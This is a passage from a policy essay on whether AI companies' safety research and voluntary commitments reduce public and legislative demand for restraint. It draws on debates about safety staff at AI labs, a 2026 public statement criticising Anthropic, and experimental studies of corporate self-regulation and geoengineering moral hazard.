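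Remmelt's opponents gave several reasons for having worried people inside AI companies. Researchers who work there can resign in protest, see the newest models early, record their concerns in writing for later investigators, and have lunch with the people building the systems. They are also already in place if the company's internal politics change. Remmelt said that employees willing to expose bad practices would be a reason to think their presence was "net good", but asked when they planned to start exposing them.

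One reader thought employees were right to wait, since the models of 2024 were not yet dangerous enough to justify giving up a career or risking prison. Remmelt feared that by the time the models were that dangerous, the companies would have too much money and political influence for anyone to restrain them. Employees could already provide evidence for lawsuits about copyrighted training data or unsafe uses in hospitals. A worried employee therefore has to be willing to speak before the danger is obvious, and outsiders have no good way of knowing in advance who will.

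### Objections to the kind of research

Some critics of safety teams object to what the teams study. Remmelt accepts that safety research can make a big difference to specialised AI with a narrow purpose, and would welcome company staff who tried to narrow what their models are for. In other discussions, critics complained that most research concerns present chatbots, with no clear plan for applying the results to far more capable systems. One person suggested working on problems that will appear only in those systems, partly because companies have less commercial use for the solutions. Another asked how anyone could do that, since nobody yet knows what those problems are.

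A defender of ordinary alignment research argued that people usually solve hard problems by first solving easier, related ones, and that anyone who thinks AI safety is an exception should explain why. Remmelt put the burden of proof on those who claim they can make a potentially very dangerous system safe. Both demands are reasonable because they concern different claims. A researcher can do useful preliminary work without being able to promise that the final system will be safe.

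PauseAI US's caution about technical work led to a similar exchange. The critic who called this caution insane said that the problem with bad alignment research is its poor quality, not that it might speed up AI. The other person supported many kinds of alignment research, even ones likely to fail, and objected mainly to work that deserves a different label, such as making a chatbot refuse to discuss a political controversy. Both saw better research as the remedy. Better research would help make AI safer, but it would not reduce any reassurance effect, because a company with an excellent research programme would look at least as trustworthy as one with a poor programme.

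### Staying in the job and speaking out

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) propose a way for employees to do safety work without endorsing the race. They address people who joined AI companies to make them safer, who think the race is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and who would prefer a ban. They argue that such people should state these views publicly, and that those with influence should press their employer to let staff speak without retaliation and should announce any refusal. They also argue that the wider AI safety community should praise those who speak out and be deeply suspicious of the motives of those who join and stay silent.

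Bagiński and Buteau argue that silence prevents worried people from finding out how many others agree with them, and gives an excuse to people who want the jobs for other reasons. Fixing these problems doesn't require anyone to resign, so the proposal avoids the replacement objection.

Some employees took up the invitation in the comments. One, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, wrote with about 70% confidence that a worldwide halt to AI progress lasting a few decades would be a substantial improvement. This person often said such things inside the company and had not suffered much for it. Two people at OpenAI opposed a pause, though one strongly supported colleagues' freedom to call for one. Silence therefore doesn't always hide support for a ban, and a rule that treats silence as suspicious will cast suspicion on some people who simply disagree with a ban.

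The DeepMind researcher thought the proposal would achieve little, because a ban was not politically realistic and policymakers had already heard warnings from people such as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI. The researcher would have been shocked if more than 50 of the company's thousands of employees made such a statement. The researcher also thought that managers might come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop taking their advice on which techniques to use. In the researcher's view, an internal memo, or alarming examples of model behaviour posted in a popular company channel, would probably persuade more colleagues at less risk.

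The critic who disagreed with the DeepMind researcher about mass resignations agreed that brave attempts to change a company from within might be even better than public statements, at least for people without a public profile. But the critic thought a dozen respected people at one company could make the idea of a halt acceptable there. The critic had also heard from several elected officials who noticed that AI companies warn of danger but never ask the government to stop everyone, themselves included. This account is second-hand and comes from an advocate of a halt, but it is testimony that some politicians treat the companies' behaviour as evidence about the risk, as step 2 requires.

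According to the DeepMind researcher, large companies tend to let staff talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and company press officers often have the right to edit a podcast. The researcher thinks audiences should assume that nobody in this position is speaking their mind completely, but acknowledged that someone who took the researcher's own podcast appearance at face value might draw some incorrect conclusions. The researcher considered this a real drawback, but thought the influence gained inside the company outweighed it.

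It is hard to establish how much that influence matters. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind had come to believe that quiet persuasion achieves little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo against speaking honestly. The former employee said people in Washington had tried it for years before ChatGPT made their approach irrelevant by changing what people there could say about AI. Someone else pointed out that officials in this example were responding to a striking product, so it isn't evidence that they respond to outspoken individuals.

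An internal memo may make a company's models safer, but legislators never see it, so it can't correct their impression that the company's experts are content. Someone who cares mainly about safety could reasonably choose private persuasion, but someone who thinks restraint matters more, and that the experts' silence is holding it back, has a strong reason to prefer public statements, even if they somewhat reduce the researcher's influence.

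In July 2026, researchers at AI companies signed a public letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). *Fortune* called the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories did not ask the government to stop their employers, so they fell well short of what Bagiński and Buteau wanted. But they did show that employees could discuss slowing the whole industry without first quitting.

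### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, opponents tried to discredit its reputation for safety with *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Its signatories also allege that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and reported in its newsletter that it had more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

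Remmelt had made a similar charge in 2024, but this time it came from Nobel laureates, Fields medallists and leading figures in AI safety, including Soares and Krueger. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) set out the organisers' case in more detail. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) summarises their case that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) describes Anthropic losing allies that helped to make it. If Anthropic's reputation rests partly on the safety movement's approval, publicly withdrawing that approval is a more direct remedy than replacing one researcher with another.

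Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. At the stock exchange the next day, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR. He added that AI will go far better if people are obsessed with safety than if they pay it little attention. These remarks repeat the claim that the signatories reject and do not address the lobbying or the change to the pause commitment. Anthropic's earlier argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe is a more substantial reply on the pause commitment.

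Investors bought the shares anyway, but they had a day at most to take in the statement, so the sale is weak evidence about its effect. The sale also doesn't show that safety branding influenced them, because they might have paid as much for a fast-growing AI company without a reputation for safety. Nobody appears to have measured what legislators thought of Anthropic before and after the statement.

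People who lose trust in Anthropic don't necessarily demand restraint. The signatories include campaigners for a pause as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had accused Anthropic in February of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety". She thinks the company worries too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its chatbots do now. Anthropic also uses its reputation to warn people about AI. A legislator who decides that its talk of safety is just marketing may regulate the company more strictly, or may dismiss its warnings as marketing too.

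## How voluntary action by companies affects demand for regulation

Companies sometimes voluntarily limit their own conduct to prevent a law that would require more of them. This is called forestalling. Most research on it comes from environmental policy and concerns companies' promises, so it is mainly relevant to voluntary commitments.

### Why companies might act before a law passes

Consumers have to spend time and money to get a law passed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model in which companies can take advantage of this by reducing pollution just enough that a campaign for further cuts is no longer worth the effort.

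In an invented example, a law would be worth 60 to consumers, and organising a campaign for it would cost them 50. If companies do nothing, consumers organise, get the law passed and gain 10. If companies instead voluntarily make improvements worth 15 to consumers, the law would add only 45, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody organises. Consumers gain 15 rather than the 10 they would have gained by campaigning. The companies also gain, as long as the voluntary measures cost them less than the law would have.

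The companies could have offered slightly less. If the law is worth *B* to consumers, the campaign costs them *C* and the voluntary measures are worth *v*, they organise only when *B* − *v* is larger than *C*. To prevent a campaign, companies have to provide at least *B* − *C*, which is 10 in the example. Consumers would have gained the same amount from organising, so those who understand their own interests never accept less than a campaign would have brought them.

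The cost of campaigning also affects how much companies offer. If it rose to 70, no campaign would be worthwhile and companies could safely do nothing. If it fell to 20, they would have to provide improvements worth 40. Maxwell and colleagues used data on toxic chemical releases to test whether companies respond to political threats. They treated rising membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies facing a greater threat cut their releases. This supports the part of the model about companies, but it doesn't show that people then stopped asking for laws, which the reassurance effect requires.

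Maxwell and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, self-regulation in the model is a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses, once the costs of influencing policy are included. In the example, consumers do better mainly because they save the 50 they would have spent on a campaign. The environmental improvements are worth only 15, when they could have been worth 60.

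Consumers also have to judge the voluntary measures correctly. If they have a false sense of security and believe the measures are worth 15 when the true value is 3, they still don't organise, and they get 3 when they could have had 10.

Even an accurate judgement may not protect people who take no part in the campaign. Suppose the law would have been worth another 600 to foreigners and future generations, and the voluntary measures are worth only 150 to them. Companies need to satisfy only the people who might organise, so these groups lose 450. Much of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would go to such people.

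Thomas Lyon, who co-wrote the model, explained it for general readers in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, a 2003 article in *Regulation* magazine. He thought voluntary action was unlikely to harm the public, because activists who find it inadequate can still use the resources they have saved to press for a law. They might also get a stronger law by building on what companies have already done.

This defence works best when people can see that the voluntary measures are failing and still have time to respond. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later economic model, also finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs, but adds that it leads to delays. A few years' delay in controlling an ordinary pollutant does some damage that a later law can limit, but when the danger is human extinction, a law passed after voluntary measures have failed is useless.

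### Whole industries and single companies

The chemical industry is Lyon's main example of forestalling. After toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, a survey found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco and nuclear power companies. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of voluntary measures on health, safety and the environment, and required its members to take part. A former president of the association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

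Lyon says one of the main aims of Responsible Care was to forestall excessive government intervention. Lyon thinks action by a whole industry can convince politicians and the public that the worst problems have been solved and that their effort would be better spent elsewhere. This is close to steps 2 and 3 of the argument about AI. But the industry's aims are not evidence that it succeeded, and Lyon does not estimate how many laws Responsible Care prevented.

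Voluntary action by a single company can also increase demand for regulation. DuPont was the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, called for production to fall by half by 1999. After new evidence of damage in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. By June 1990, governments had tightened the agreement to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and many people credited DuPont's decision with prompting them.

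By giving up CFCs voluntarily, DuPont had shown that doing so was affordable, and governments could conclude that they could make other companies do the same at a reasonable cost. DuPont also stood to gain from regulation, because its patents had expired, CFCs had become a low-margin business, and it had a large lead in producing the alternatives. A company that has already paid for a safeguard may therefore welcome a law that makes its competitors pay too.

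The same reasoning could apply if an AI company developed an affordable way to prevent some kind of misuse. Legislators who had feared that a safety standard would cripple the industry would have one less reason to oppose it. In the CFC case, though, new evidence of harm probably contributed to the stricter rules along with DuPont's announcement.

Voluntary programmes can also follow the defeat of a law, which makes the historical record easy to misread. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax to limit climate change, but gave up by June after fierce resistance. Later that year it presented a plan based on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Because the tax had already failed, the combination of many voluntary programmes and no energy tax does not show that the programmes weakened demand for the tax.

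Lyon still thinks such programmes can make legislation less likely. If companies expect the government to offer help and good publicity once a bill fails, they have more reason to fight the bill. This would reduce restraint at step 4 without reassuring anybody, because companies would lobby harder while voters still wanted the same laws.

### Experiments with voters, activists and officials

Experiments can separate the effect of voluntary action from other causes by telling people about the action and asking which laws they want. The largest set of such experiments, in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), tested whether modest voluntary measures reduce demand for much stricter government rules among people who might push for such rules.

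They recruited five samples in the United States:

- 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, in late 2013
- 1,722 people who had signed an online petition asking Congress to act on climate change, in February 2014
- 1,708 adults from the general public, in April 2014
- 923 government officials, in 2015
- 608 more officials, in October 2016

The questions covered six issues, and most participants answered on two or three of them. For each issue, participants first read arguments for and against a strict measure and said whether they supported it. For example, they might read that bluefin tuna populations were very low but that a ban on selling the fish would put many people out of work. The researchers then asked them to suppose that companies had taken a voluntary step, and asked again whether they supported the measure.

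The voluntary step involved either all or half of the companies in the industry, and it was either substantial or modest. For example, tuna companies might agree to stop fishing in 40% or 20% of the waters where bluefin live. For plastic packaging, the strict measure was a ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink, and the voluntary step was a promise by manufacturers that their containers would have at least 70% or at least 30% recycled content. The other issues were fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides that may kill bees, and wind turbines that kill birds.

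Some of the modest steps were little more than what the government already required. On insecticides, manufacturers offered farmers free training in safe use, which Malhotra and colleagues considered only slightly more than the instructions already required on labels. In the more substantial version, manufacturers also refused to sell to farmers whose crops attract bees. On fuel efficiency, the modest promise of 40 miles per gallon was similar to the average standard car makers already had to meet by 2020, whereas the proposed law required 60.

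Malhotra and colleagues measured support on a seven-point scale and converted it to run from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in support after people read about the voluntary step. Each range spans three averages, one each for the first, second and third issues that participants considered.

| Voluntary step | Audubon affiliates | Petition signers | Officials, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company, substantial | −21 to −20 | −19 to −17 | −12 to −11 |
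| Every company, modest | −16 to −13 | −13 to −10 | −10 to −7 |
| Half of companies, substantial | −3 to −2 | −1 | −2 to +1 |
| Half of companies, modest | −3 to −1 | 0 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

One step on the original scale equals about 17 points, so a substantial effort by a whole industry moved Audubon affiliates slightly more than one step. That is a large change for people who cared enough about the environment to join or support a campaigning organisation. Officials moved less, but even a modest effort by every company moved them about half a step.

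The general public also became less supportive of strict rules, and again the effect was larger when the whole industry joined. Unlike the activists, the public did not distinguish between substantial and modest efforts. If voters react to AI companies' promises in the same way, the companies could benefit as much politically from a weak commitment as from a strong one, provided enough of them signed it.

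The second group of officials considered four of the six issues, in random order, and read that 50%, 55%, 75%, 95% or 100% of an industry was taking part. The ranges below again cover averages calculated separately by the order in which officials saw the issues.

| Share of the industry taking part | Change in officials' support |
|---|---|
| 50% | −4 to −1 |
| 55% | −2 to −1 |
| 75% | −5 to −4 |
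| 95% | −11 to −7 |
| 100% | −16 to −12 |

Support fell about one and a half times as much when all companies participated as when 95% did. Malhotra and colleagues wrote in a 2017 draft that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies joined. In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that the effect was strongest when all companies joined, which fits these figures better.

Partial participation may also matter slightly more than the first table suggests. Each participant considered the same promise in a whole-industry and a half-industry version, and the order affected the answers. Half-industry action did not change support among Audubon affiliates who had already read about whole-industry action. Those who read the half-industry version first lowered their support by 6 points for a substantial step and 3 for a modest one. These small falls may be the more realistic result,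 because most people who hear about a company's promise have no whole-industry promise to compare it with.

Asking people the same question repeatedly can influence their answers, for instance by making them feel they should change their minds. In 2018 Malhotra and colleagues tested this with two further experiments of about 2,000 people each, one on insecticides and one on tuna. Some participants stated their initial opinion before reading about the voluntary step and others did not. The effects were about the same in both groups, so the repeated questions probably did not cause the result.

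The wording is a more serious limitation for predicting how people would react to real promises. Participants had to suppose that companies had agreed to the steps and were taking them "without being required by the government", so they did not have to decide whether the companies would keep their word. The questions also opened with the flattering statement that companies sometimes do more than the government requires. Real announcements come from companies that people may distrust, and critics often respond to them.

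The fall in support also doesn't show that anyone was fooled, because a person who wants tuna to survive has less reason to support a total ban if the whole industry leaves 40% of its waters unfished. The public's indifference to the size of the step looks less reasonable, but that is hard to judge without knowing how much people thought each step would achieve.

The results for officials are especially relevant to AI because legislators can act on their opinions directly. But only 9% of the officials invited in 2015 and 6% of those invited in 2016 completed the survey. About three-quarters of the 2015 respondents worked in local government, and only 11%, or roughly 100 people, worked at the federal level. Some of these were staff members or civil servants with no vote on legislation. Officials also aren't bound by their survey answers, and they may vote differently on a bill because a vote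 can affect their standing with donors and party leaders and their chances of re-election.

### When a promise increases support for a law

Voluntary action can also persuade people that a problem is serious enough to need a law. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies to compare this possibility with crowding out, in which hearing of a weaker measure reduces people's support for a stronger one. They asked about laws that would make a company's new practice compulsory, in areas such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs.

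They found that when companies announce changes in their practices, public support for legislation can increase, although the effect depended on a person's politics. They also suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements in campaigns to inform the public. A description of the American Bar Foundation's research project on the same question, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, gives an example of how this might happen. If a large energy company publicly recognises climate change and promises to cut its emissions, its customers and shareholders might become more willing to accept that climate change is real, and so more supportive of a law.

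Dana and Nadler's findings conflict less with those of Malhotra and colleagues than they seem to, because the two teams asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked whether the government should require what a company had already chosen to do. Such a law costs that company little, and the company's decision is evidence that the practice is affordable, as DuPont's decision was for CFCs. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary step. Someone who learns that food companies will label genetically modified products might become less keen to ban the products and keener to make labelling compulsory, but Malhotra and colleagues asked only about the ban.

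People in the two sets of studies may also have started with different knowledge. Malhotra and colleagues described the problem before asking for an initial opinion, so participants already knew that bluefin tuna were in trouble when they read about the fishing companies' promise. The promise could reassure them but could not alert them to the problem. The experiments were therefore well suited to detecting crowding out, but not the attention that a promise might bring to a neglected problem.

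### What happens when critics accuse companies of greenwashing

In the United States experiments, nobody challenged the companies' promises. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava 2022) tested the effect of challenging such promises, in a late 2019 experiment with 2,112 Swiss adults chosen to match the voting population on age, sex, education and region.

Participants first read about either plastic waste from retailers or greenhouse gas emissions from imported cars. One group then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, for comparison. A second group read a text about voluntary action by the companies, based on real corporate statements such as retailers' promise to use at least 12,000 tonnes less plastic packaging by the end of 2020. A third group read the same text, followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing.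 The article on retailers argued that replacing plastic with paper did not help the environment but let shops sell customers "a clear conscience".

Among people who read only about the voluntary action, support for regulation did not change significantly in either industry. This was true for both a law requiring companies to report on their environmental efforts and a law sharply reducing the use of disposable products or petrol and diesel cars, depending on the industry. The largest fall was 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, in support for compulsory reports by retailers. That equals less than 4 points on the 0–100 scale that Malhotra and colleagues used, and it could easily be due to chance.

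The participants' other answers suggest a reason. People who read about the voluntary action rated the companies' efforts as stronger, but they did not think the efforts did more to reduce environmental damage. In terms of the argument about AI, they noticed that someone was handling the problem but did not conclude that the problem had become smaller. Step 2 failed, so there was little basis for step 3. The American questions made this failure less likely because participants had to assume that an industry-wide measure was happening.

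People who read the accusation of greenwashing rated voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on the seven-point scale than people who read the neutral text. They were also more inclined to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' interests. But the accusation did not significantly increase support for either kind of law when Kolcava combined the two industries. The clearest exception was compulsory reporting by car importers, where support was 0.27 points higher than among people who had read only the companies' side.

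Kolcava offers several possible explanations. Support for reducing disposable products was already high, at about 5.1 out of 7, which left limited room for it to rise. Plastic waste was also a familiar subject, and many people had firm opinions about it. In the retail case, the accusation made people more likely to say that consumers were responsible for the problem. Some of them may have decided to avoid the products themselves rather than ask for a law.

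Critics who persuade the public that an AI company's safety work is just for show may therefore damage the company's reputation without creating much more demand for restraint. Kolcava concludes that petitions and organised campaigns are a better way to hold companies to account than broad shifts in public opinion. However, the experiment tested one short article, and a long campaign that named a particular law might increase demand more.

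People on the left, and people who already cared strongly about the environment, tended to support regulation less after reading about voluntary action. Support tended to rise among people on the right and those who cared less about the environment, although not by enough to rule out chance. Criticism of the companies then raised it further, in some cases significantly. Kolcava warns that these comparisons show only correlations, because nobody can randomly assign people's politics.

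If this pattern is real, a company's promise might calm the people who would otherwise have campaigned for a law while making their opponents slightly more willing to accept one. This could make the campaign less determined or the coalition broader, and average support alone would not show which had happened.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies differ widely in how much they do about safety, so a promise by one company is closer to the half-industry condition than to the whole-industry condition. The American experiments suggest that such a promise would reduce demand for strict laws only slightly. Joint commitments by several leading AI companies are closer to the whole-industry condition and more likely to be reassuring. Even then, a prominent company's refusal to sign could remind officials why they might need a law.

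It is less clear what full participation means for AI. If 95% of tuna companies protect part of the sea, the fish get most of the benefit, but if 19 out of 20 AI developers are careful, the twentieth might still cause a catastrophe. A voter who understood this would find an incomplete agreement even less reassuring in AI than in fishing. But participants in the experiments knew exactly what share of the industry had joined, whereas someone who reads that "leading AI companies" have signed a pledge may assume that it includes every important company.

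The effect of voluntary action also depends on which law is being proposed. Suppose every major AI company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. The evidence suggests that this could weaken support for a pause, which goes much further than the promise, while leaving support for compulsory testing unchanged or even raising it. Campaigners for a ban and campaigners for enforceable standards would then be right to react differently to the promise. Nobody appears to have run this comparison for AI.

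People often disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all, whereas few of the participants would have doubted that plastic becomes waste or that cars emit greenhouse gases. An AI company that announces tests for whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon also tells the public that the model might be able to. A person who had never considered the danger could become more worried. Someone who was already worried learns mainly what the company is doing about it, so the announcement is more likely to reassure them.

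Voters would also struggle to judge how much an AI company has promised. The fishing companies' promise included a figure, yet the public reacted about equally to the larger and smaller versions. A promise to test models "rigorously" has no obvious unit, and few people could say how much of the risk it removes. People might dismiss such a promise, as the Swiss participants seem to have done with real corporate statements, or they might mistake a weak promise for a strong one.

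Because the worst harms from AI would lie in the future, people also get less feedback on whether a company's promise is working. Conservationists can count dead birds near wind turbines and return to the legislature if the number doesn't fall. Smaller AI incidents may provide a similar warning, but a company could prevent most of them and still be unprepared for a much more capable system. Lyon's assurance that campaigners can always come back for a law assumes they will learn in time that the promise has failed.

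## Whether research on a technical remedy reduces support for prevention

Climate researchers have a long-running dispute that closely resembles the one about alignment. Some study geoengineering, which means large-scale intervention to cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide from the air. Others fear that this research will look like an easy fix and that politicians and the public will do less to cut emissions as a result. Researchers have tested this worry in many experiments, which mostly measure whether news of a remedy makes people think the risk is lower (step 2) and whether they then want less prevention (step 3).

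Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with sulphur particles sprayed high into the atmosphere, which would act like those from a volcanic eruption. It might work quickly and cheaply, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in place and could harm the ozone layer or change local weather. Carbon removal is slower but deals with the cause of the warming.

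### Why the worry is called moral hazard

The worry is usually called moral hazard, a term from insurance. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, give the example of property owners who take fewer precautions against fire because an insurer will pay for most of the damage. On one account they describe, geoengineering research is like the insurance policy, the government like the insurer, and the public like the property owner.

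Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, draw on the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds to argue that the term "moral hazard" may be misleading, because often no higher authority protects people from the consequences of the risks they take. An insured owner can be careless at the insurer's expense, but a society that keeps polluting because it expects a technical remedy will suffer the damage itself if the remedy fails. Much of that damage, though, will fall on later generations. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, prefer to call the problem "crowding out". That term also fits AI better, since nobody can insure humanity against a catastrophe.

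*A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard* (Reynolds, 2015) argues that doing less prevention once a substitute is available could leave people and the environment better off. Governments also promote other measures that might reduce prevention, such as adapting to a warmer climate, and nobody treats this as a reason to stop. Reynolds concludes that the worry does not justify restricting the research, but identifies three ways it could lead to real harm.

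The argument about substitutes is the climate version of justified reassurance. The experiments can test whether people become less worried, but not whether that change is justified.

### Experiments on solar geoengineering

*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports an early experiment on 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants who had learned about geoengineering were more open-minded about evidence of climate change and disagreed less about its significance. Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, said the result cast doubt on the idea that geoengineering could "lull the public into complacency" (World Economic Forum, *Will geoengineering end the debate over climate change*, 2015).

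Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization*, objected that participants had read an unrealistic account of geoengineering. A later American experiment found that reading about geoengineering did not make conservatives less sceptical about climate change. People can also be willing to accept evidence of a problem without supporting laws to prevent it, so Kahan's result is better evidence about step 2 than about step 3.

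Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Each offset cost €1 and covered 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Everyone first read a basic text about climate change, and one group also read about the risks and benefits of spraying particles into the stratosphere. That group bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 among people who had read only the basic text and 4.22 among people who had read extra material about future climate change.

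Those differences could be due to chance. After adjusting for people's attitudes, age and education, the researchers estimated that the information about spraying led people to buy about 0.8 more offsets, a statistically significant effect. In the group that read about spraying, 42% said it had made them more alarmed about climate change and 3% said it had made them less alarmed. But people whose alarm had not changed also bought more. Merk et al. suggest that participants saw spraying as a threat and wanted to make it less likely.

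Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among people who had just read about solar geoengineering and 65.5% among those who had not. This difference, too, became statistically significant only after adjustment. The increase came from people who favour equality or collective responsibility. Support rose from 80% to 86% among those who favour equality, but stayed at 46% among those who favour hierarchy.

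The adjustments are a weakness in both studies. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the adjustments relied partly on questions participants answered after reading about geoengineering. If the reading changed those answers, adjusting for them can distort the comparison. The two studies are therefore fairly good evidence that support did not fall much, but weak evidence that it rose.

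Larger and more careful experiments have mostly found no effect in either direction. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hid the purpose of their study from 2,284 Americans by mixing the climate text with others on abortion and gene editing. One comparison group read about ordinary ways to cut emissions, so a reminder of climate change alone could not explain a difference. Participants could donate money they had earned in the study to climate charities and click on links to petitions. They also gave their views on a carbon tax and said whether they intended to cut their own emissions. Reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on any of these, and further tests indicated any effect was too small to matter much.

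Merk and Wagner reached about 340,000 people on Facebook with appeals on behalf of a large American environmental group. Mentioning solar geoengineering or carbon removal had little effect on their responses unless the message was extreme. In Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024), Gernot Wagner says that wildly exaggerated descriptions can produce moral hazard or its opposite, but sensible ones produce neither.

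Antoan and colleagues surveyed 2,509 Americans in April 2024. Some read a balanced description of solar geoengineering, some read about the need to cut emissions, some read both and some read neither. Average support for eight climate policies did not change significantly in any group. But reading about geoengineering made people less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts, and more inclined to think that delay would lead to the use of unproven and harmful technologies.

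So people can take a remedy as bad news and still want the same laws as before. Presumably good news can also leave their policy views unchanged, so an alignment result could make voters less worried without reducing support for a safety bill. Antoan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the pattern Cherry and colleagues found. If anything, liberals responded slightly less favourably to the information than other people, though that difference could be due to chance.

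### Carbon removal and optimistic descriptions

The experiment that most closely matches steps 2 and 3 concerned carbon removal. Wolske, one of the researchers, says people might think carbon removal solves climate change and so care less about cutting emissions, or they might take the need for it as a sign that the problem is severe.

In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017), 984 American adults read about different forms of carbon removal. Reading about some forms, or about carbon removal in general terms, indirectly reduced support for cutting emissions. People who had read about carbon removal saw climate change as less of a threat, and people who saw less of a threat were less supportive of policies to cut emissions.

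An indirect effect is weaker evidence than a direct fall in support, because the researchers randomly assigned what each person read but not how threatened each person felt. Someone who feels little threat may oppose climate policy for other reasons, such as a general dislike of regulation, and would have opposed it without any news of a remedy.

The same four researchers (Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues) later tested whether different descriptions of carbon removal could explain why studies disagreed. This time they also gave the comparison group information about climate change, and they found no loss of support for climate policy. The 2017 result is therefore a reason to take the reassurance effect seriously, but it does not reliably estimate the effect's size.

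How optimistically geoengineering is described seems to matter more than which type it is. Antoan and colleagues recount an earlier American experiment in which a highly optimistic text about solar geoengineering suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change. Support for cutting emissions fell among people who read that text, but not among those who read a more moderate one. The optimistic text nearly told readers that prevention was unnecessary, so the fall in support mainly shows that some of them believed it.

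### Small measures and the feeling of progress

Crowding out appears more often when the remedy is small and painless. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. Participants who first reported what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster were less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. The effect was larger among people who had done more. Werfel argues that thinking about their own efforts gave people the impression that enough progress had been made.

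Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, a New Zealand study of 1,846 owners of small rural properties, found something similar. Owners who read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste became less supportive of climate policy for agriculture. By contrast, *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only in certain circumstances, including when the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry.

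In six experiments published in 2019, a team of behavioural scientists asked participants to imagine that they were policymakers and decide what to introduce. The weaker measure was a nudge, a policy that steers people without removing any of their choices. Electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable energy unless they opted out. The stronger measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

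In some of the experiments, everyone read about both policies, but only some people had the option of introducing the nudge. In others, people decided on one policy before the other. The table shows how many supported the tax.

| Participants and type of nudge | Tax as the only option, or first | Nudge also an option, or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online, green energy | 70% | 55% |
| 402 people online, green energy | 45% | 26% |
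| 400 people online, retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people online, green energy | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, green energy | 76% | 59% |

A nudge about retirement savings had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to introduce two policies at once. Crowding out also occurred among the policy graduates surveyed, just over half of whom had held jobs that involved public policy, so training and experience evidently did not prevent it. The tax did not reduce support for the nudge.

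Participants generally thought the nudge would be at least as effective as the tax, although the researchers say the tax would achieve far more. The last experiment tested whether correcting this mistake would increase support for the tax. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among people who considered the nudge first. When the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72%. Explaining that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes increased support equally well. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

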